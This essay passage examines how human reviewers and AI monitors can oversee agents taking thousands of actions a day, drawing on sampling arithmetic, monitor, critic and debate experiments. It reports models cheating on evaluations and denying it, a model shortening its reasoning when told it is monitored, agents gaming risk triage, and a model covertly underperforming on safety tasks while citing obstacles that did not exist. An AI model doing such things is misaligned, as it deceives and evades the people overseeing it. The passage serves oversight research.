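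But review is only one of the human stages, and the study does not isolate its effect. Developers also have to decide what to build and when to ship it, and a release today may contain more changes than one three years ago. Some of the unreleased code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that total use of new apps did not rise, even where the number of new apps grew sharply.

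### What a random sample can find

If reviewers can examine only 9% of actions, they can choose them at random, which works well for a fault that keeps recurring. If a fault occurs *n* times, the chance that reviewers examine at least one instance is $1-(1-c)^n$, and the chance that they recognise at least one is $1-(1-cd)^n$. With the figures for the five reviewers, the results are as follows.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance that reviewers examine it at least once | Chance that they recognise it at least once |
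|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 61% | 12% |
| 50 | 99% | 46% |
| 250 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A fault that occurs 50 times a day would therefore have about a 95% chance of being found within five days. Recognising one instance can be enough, because the company can then search its records for the others. Random sampling offers almost no protection against a fault that happens once, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a customer database.

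The last column assumes that reviewers have a separate 13.6% chance of recognising the fault each time they see it. They may instead recognise some kinds of fault every time and others never. If they can recognise 13.6% of kinds, the chance of discovering a fault that occurs 50 times is about 13% instead of 46%, and hardly rises if the fault occurs more often. Hidden reasoning may well be a kind that reviewers never recognise, and the accountant would probably find it only by running paired tests on some of the sampled claims.

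A sample also gives a much better estimate of how common faults are when reviewers check it carefully. Suppose they examine 900 random actions and find nothing wrong. If they never miss a fault, they can be fairly confident that there were fewer than about 32 among the day's 10,000 actions, because with 32 they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. If they detect only 13.6% of faults, they can be equally confident only that there were fewer than about 243. A company that reports "no problems found" should therefore also report what share of planted faults its reviewers detect.

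### Choosing cases by risk and reversibility

To catch rare, severe faults, reviewers need to look where the damage could be greatest. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions, such as payments to new bank accounts or changes to customer records, could do serious harm. If the five reviewers examine only these, they can check all 500 and spend 3.6 minutes on each. Under random sampling, each of these actions would have a 9% chance of being checked.

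Whether an action can be undone matters as well as its size. If an agent moves a file into the wrong folder, somebody can move it back tomorrow, so a later check does almost as much good as approval beforehand. An email to 5,000 customers has to be right before it goes out because it can't be taken back. A company can also make actions easier to undo, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or holding payments for two days. It can then require advance approval only for actions that nobody can undo.

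But an action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. Passi and Singh warn that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow. Correcting a wrong exchange rate in a table takes seconds, but an agent may have used it in 400 invoices before anyone notices.

This approach is weak because someone must sort the cases before anyone reviews them. A firm that sorts expense claims by amount would probably put the £240 dinner in the routine pile, even though the line about the finance director makes it one of the claims most worth examining. The model could rate the risk of its own actions, but its rating would be another self-explanation that people cannot trust. A separate AI system could do the sorting, but people would then never see the cases it wrongly marks as routine.

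Sorting does not have to be very accurate to beat random sampling. If reviewers examine everything they receive, even a poor set of rules that identified a third of the dangerous actions would let them see that third, compared with 9% under random sampling. But reviewers cannot see a consistent sorting error, and an agent trained or instructed to avoid delays might learn to describe its actions in ways that keep them in the routine pile.

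The company can guard against this by sampling the routine pile too. If the reviewers spend three minutes on each of the 500 high-risk actions, they have 300 minutes left, enough to examine 150 of the 9,500 routine ones at two minutes each. If the rules wrongly classify one kind of dangerous action as routine 50 times a day, the reviewers have about a 55% chance of examining an example on any given day, and about 98% over five days. They still have to recognise that it is dangerous, and they will probably miss a dangerous action that the rules misclassify only once.

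He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Deciding in advance matters because a reviewer sorting a queue at the end of a long day will be tempted to label whatever remains as low-risk.

### Should review slow the work down?

Some people think teams should limit what agents produce rather than leave reviewers to cope with it. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog about software and AI, Jon Udell objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it "cedes authority to the machines". He argues that teams should keep working as they always have and invite agents to join them, and that they should not let agents create pull requests nobody can review.

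The legal news site Above the Law makes a similar argument about legal work. It supports drafting with AI but argues that the process then has to slow down enough for people to keep up. In its view, a 30-minute edit of an AI's brief is no substitute for four lawyers reading a draft a combined 30 times in a week.

If the company in the earlier example required approval for every action, its five reviewers would let through about 900 actions a day instead of 10,000. With 1% of actions faulty, about eight faults a day would get through instead of about 99. Nearly all of that improvement comes from taking fewer actions, since the reviewers still stop only one or two faults a day. An approved action is hardly safer than an unchecked one, and the company gives up about 9,000 sound actions a day.

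A company could get the same reduction without any reviewers by limiting its agents to 900 actions a day. Review has an advantage over such a cap if the pace depends on whether people understand the work. A reviewer who does not understand a change can hold it until someone explains it, which gives problems with earlier changes time to appear before hundreds more changes build on them. That benefit disappears if she is expected to clear the queue by approving changes she does not understand.

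In practice, the limit is hard to keep in place. The company that He and colleagues studied had a review process, but it bypassed that process for more of the work when output tripled. The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so a manager who let work wait for a reviewer would have appeared to be failing.

AI developers face the same pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found, in an analysis published in November, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A review process will probably limit the pace only if the people responsible for it can block work without losing out themselves.

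### Reviewing plans, permissions and results

Another proposal is to review whole tasks instead of single actions. If a typical task takes 50 actions, then 10,000 actions make up 200 tasks. The five reviewers could spend nine minutes on each task, perhaps half on the plan and half on the result. Coverage would go from 9% of actions to 100% of tasks without more staff, though the two percentages are not directly comparable.

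People may also be better at judging plans than commands, and Claude Code users reject plans much more often. But a plan is the model's own description of what it will do, and the model may leave out a step or depart from the plan later. If the plan says "clean up the customer records", the reviewer cannot tell which records the agent will merge as duplicates. She can ask for a more specific plan, such as a list of the records to merge, and software can then check that the agent changed no others.

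A reviewer who checks results can use evidence that does not come from the model, as when the accountant compares a month's payments with the bank statement. But she can still miss a bad method, as with the agent in the biology laboratory that measured one fly instead of all of them. Checking the result is also too late if the agent has already sent confidential data to a stranger. Reviewers could therefore spend part of their time on a random sample of complete records, comparing what each agent did with what it had planned.

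*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that academic reviewers should change what they examine and mostly ignore the writing, because one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Reviewers used to treat clear and thorough prose as a sign of careful work, but AI has made such prose easy to produce. The accountant could likewise mostly ignore the model's explanations.

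Permissions are the most promising of the three for preventing rare disasters. An agent with no access to the customer database cannot delete it in any of its 10,000 actions, whether or not a reviewer picks the right action to check and recognises the danger. A person can review the permissions once, and again when the agent's job changes.

But the limits have to match what the agent can do. A company might forbid an agent to delete files but let it run any script it writes, including one that deletes them. Tight permissions also stop useful work, and a reviewer has to consider each request for an exception. If the company grants most requests to save time, the agent will soon have broad permissions, each with an approval on record.

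## Using other AI systems to help human reviewers

A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could have a second AI system examine all of them and send the suspicious ones to its five human reviewers to judge. It could also use AI to help the reviewers judge each case. A critic model could point out possible errors for the reviewers to check, or two models could debate by arguing for opposite answers, and the reviewers would decide which answer is right.

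### A monitor that selects cases

An AI monitor examines another model's outputs, actions or chain of thought and flags problems. A company can use one to select cases for people as follows:

1. The company writes down what counts as a violation, such as a payment to an account that nobody has verified.
2. The monitor reads the record of each action and gives it a score for how suspicious it looks.
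3. Every action that scores above a threshold goes to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer investigates and decides whether to allow, block or reverse the action.

Using a monitor to choose which actions people review can greatly increase the number of faults they stop. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are faulty, and the monitor flags 81 of them along with 3% of the sound ones. The reviewers then have 378 cases and nearly five minutes for each. If that is enough time to consult something like the office diary and recognise 80% of the faults they examine, they stop about 65 faults a day, compared with three or four if the cases were selected at random. But if they recognise only 13.6%, like the testers who saw dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they stop about 11, because the monitor only selects cases and doesn't help reviewers judge them.

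A more sensitive monitor can make the result worse. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, so that the monitor flags 90 of the faults but also 15% of the sound actions, for a total of 1,575 cases. At four minutes each, the reviewers can check only 450, and if they take them in order of arrival, they stop only about 21 faults. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would avoid much of this loss.

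Reviewers will not see the faults a monitor misses unless they also sample the cases it did not flag. AISI faced this problem when it used a monitor to check whether five leading models cheated in cybersecurity evaluations, for example by looking up answers online. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the monitor found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, with 475 runs per model. These rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

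Asking the models would not have been enough, because they described their own behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often wrote nothing about cheating in their chains of thought. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI is relying on manual review and an AI monitor for now.

### A critic that suggests what to check

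An AI critic reads one output and lists possible errors or points to investigate. The reviewer decides which of them matter. For the £240 dinner, a critic might write, "The receipt doesn't name a client. Does the diary show one?"

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a simple form of this help, in which GPT-4 suggested how people could check its own answers. They recruited 106 freelancers based in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question:

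1. The participant saw two possible answers and estimated the probability that each was right.
2. She read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also saw a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate that answer.
3. She revised her estimate.
4. She researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

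GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, participants on average scored no higher than they would have by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. The research questions may even have done some harm, since the group that received them did significantly worse in the first of the study's two waves, though not in the second.

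After doing their own research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing against it.

That is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong and a search exposes 30% of the wrong ones. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 25% to about 19%, which justifies a little more confidence. But when a search does expose an error, confidence should fall sharply. Good research should therefore lower average confidence in the wrong answers, but in the experiment that confidence rose. Participants may have overestimated what their searches could reveal or discounted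 what they found. The material they found may also have been misleading, since only 12 questions had wrong answers, and many web pages may be misleading on the same questions GPT-4 got wrong.

For each of those 12 questions, a specialist examined the research questions GPT-4 had suggested. Every list contained at least one that was likely to help a non-expert find the truth, but on average only 39% of the suggestions were that good. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. Participants who saw the lists became less confident in the right answers than participants who did not, but just as confident in the wrong ones.

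This is weak evidence against critics in general. The model dates from 2023, the participants were not specialists, and a list of things to research is less useful than a specific objection. An accountant told that a receipt names no client can check the receipt immediately, while a freelancer told to research the exceptions to the hearsay rule still has to understand them. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested.

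### Two models arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge models more knowledgeable than themselves. Two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question, each can attack the other's argument, and a person decides which copy is right. In the expense case, one copy might argue that the dinner counts as client entertainment. The other would reply that no client appears on the receipt, and the first would have to name one. The accountant could then look for that name in the diary.

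The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. If a judge finds a fluent but false argument as convincing as a true one, hearing both helps her no more than hearing one.

Recchia et al. cite experiments by Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) in which debate led to better judgments than "consultancy", where the judge hears from one adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. This gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only 50% of the time.

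A model in real use might be right 90% of the time. If debate brought judges' accuracy to 80%, it would look very successful in such an experiment, but an organisation would do better to accept every answer the model gave. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare new methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it has chosen. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy.

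Their own smaller experiment came closer to debate. They asked 192 people to answer four questions each with help from a chat with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw an argument the model had written for each of the two answers.

| Who answered | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who chatted with the model and saw both arguments | 73% |

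The people who only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw both arguments did about as well as the model, so the arguments may have prevented some mistakes, but they did not make it worthwhile to involve a person. However, neither side could reply to the other, and a full debate relies on replies to expose false claims. The students who read arguments for and against an answer in Palod and colleagues' experiment did not see replies either.

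### How a team can succeed without overseeing the model

In a well-known 2022 study that seems to contradict all this, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

In the transcripts of 399 conversations about factual questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

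They suggest this happened because many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right on 70% of the questions she knows and 70% of those she doesn't. Alone, she scores about 48% if she guesses the rest. With the model, she scores 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, which is 79%. This is higher than either would score alone, even though she hasn't examined any of the model's arguments.

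If *k* is the share of questions she knows and *a* is the model's accuracy on those questions, the team's advantage over the model alone is

$$k(1-a)$$

In the example, the advantage is 9 percentage points. If a better model is right on 98% of the questions she knows, the advantage shrinks to 0.6 points. She never catches an error on the questions she does not know, regardless of how good the model is. Recchia and colleagues therefore reject the strategy as a form of oversight.

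The transcripts do not prove that cross-examination was useless. People probably send more messages when a question is hard, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if each message helped a little. The explanation also covers only the factual questions. In a second task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish reading, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

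An accountant's advantage over a model may last longer than that of someone answering general knowledge questions, because the accountant may have records that the model lacks. A model can learn contract law from its training data, but it can't learn that an employee was on leave on the day of a dinner they claimed as an expense unless someone gives it the diary that records the leave.

### When the monitor misses what the model misses

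A monitor adds little if it goes wrong in the same cases as the model it checks, which is called correlated failure. This can happen because both have the same blind spot. For example, if both treat four diners as proof of a client dinner, the monitor won't flag the £240 claim. It can also happen because the monitor accepts the model's explanation, as when METR's analysis agents adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

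Suppose the expense model approves 1,000 claims, 50 of them bad, and the accountant sees only those that a monitor disputes. A monitor whose weaknesses differ from the model's might dispute 40 of the bad claims, so she would never see the other 10. A monitor that shares the model's weaknesses might dispute only 15, so she would never see 35. The second monitor would send her fewer cases, and a manager could easily mistake that for a sign that the expense model was working well.

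AISI recently tested one OpenAI model as a monitor of another. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it could read only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. According to Exame, the monitor was GPT-6.2 Astra and the records came from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

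The rise of 32 percentage points came when the monitor also saw the chain of thought. Shared blind spots alone cannot explain it, because the same monitor examined the actions both times. Perhaps reasoning from a closely related model was especially likely to persuade the monitor. AISI could test this by giving the same chains of thought to another developer's model.

OpenAI did not publish the number of records. If both percentages refer to the same records, there were at least 37, the smallest number that gives both percentages after rounding (7 missed the first time and 19 the second). Even with only 37, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance if the records were independent. The more serious limitation is that all of them came from one simulation. If they were repeated attempts at similar tasks, we would learn little about other settings even from a larger number of records.

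The two miss rates also don't account for false alarms. If the monitor flagged fewer innocent records after reading the chains, it may have become less likely to flag any record, and a lower threshold might recover some of the missed violations. If it flagged as many innocent records as before, the chains had made it worse at distinguishing violations from innocent records.

Chains of thought have helped in other cases. Exame also mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in which reading the chain revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it was given only the actions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the chains, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026). But he already knew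 an attack had taken place and wanted to know why, whereas a monitor has to decide whether anything is wrong.

Whether a chain of thought helps probably depends on how suspicious the actions look without it. Deleting a file looks routine, but a chain that reads "this removes the evidence" makes the violation obvious. Opening a colleague's private messages is suspicious by itself, and may seem acceptable if the agent's chain reads "the user needs the flight number."

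A company could therefore run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the chain of thought, and send a case to a reviewer if either run flags it. In AISI's test, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, and fewer if the second run caught any that the first missed. Reviewers would have to check the false alarms from both runs. The second run may also become less useful if models write less when told that a monitor is reading. Infobae quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra shortened its chain of thought in one test simply because testers had told it about the monitoring.

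### What people still have to do

Someone has to test the monitor on cases where the right answer is known. This is easier than testing an accountant, who may get tired or resent the test. A firm can give the monitor 500 planted faults in an afternoon, and if it catches 81% of them, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably within about three or four percentage points of that. But planted faults may differ from the model's real ones, and the concern about correlated failure is with the real ones. The firm should therefore also test the monitor on faults found in other ways, such as through complaints, audits and paired tests, and repeat the exercise whenever it replaces the monitor or the model being monitored.

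The people checking a monitor also need to confirm that it receives every action. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system that could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Human reviewers should also look at work that AI monitors have not flagged. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a problem that its researchers noticed before its monitors did. On safety tasks, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. The chain of thought in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

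OpenAI then confirmed the problem by giving Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capability tasks. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He thinks it may regard the safety tasks as dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. The researchers who used Astra could see that something was wrong because they knew how the work ought to go.

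Setting the threshold is also a human decision, because it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A firm might accept 50 false alarms to stop one payment to a fraudster, but not to stop one taxi fare that is £2 over the limit. It can set a low threshold for suspected fraud and a high one for small overspends, as long as its reviewers have time to check everything that is flagged.

People also decide cases where the model and the monitor disagree or two debaters reach a stalemate. Human involvement tends to lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge. But in a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Recchia and colleagues cite, people and AI together outperformed either alone where people were more accurate to begin with. A firm should therefore send the accountant disputes that she can resolve with evidence such as the diary. If two models disagree about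 a point of tax law that she doesn't know, she would do better to hold the payment and ask a tax adviser than to choose the more persuasive argument.

### The monitor's reasons are self-explanations too

When a monitor flags a claim, it usually gives a reason, and that reason may be as unfaithful as the model's own. Suppose it flags the £240 dinner and writes, "The receipt names no client." The accountant can confirm this by looking at the receipt, so the real cause of the flag matters little for this claim. But the monitor may have flagged the claim because of the employee's foreign surname. If it does this regularly, employees with foreign surnames will face more checks than others, and each check will come with a valid reason. The firm would have to run paired tests on the monitor to find out.

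An explanation of why the monitor did not flag a claim is harder to use. "No violation: the dinner qualifies as client entertainment" only repeats the model's conclusion, and the accountant will probably never read it because unflagged claims do not reach her. The same applies to a critic that finds no errors. If the firm adds another model to review the monitor's reasons, that model will produce its own reasons. At some point a person has to compare a verdict with something none of the models wrote, such as the bank statement or the answer to a planted case.
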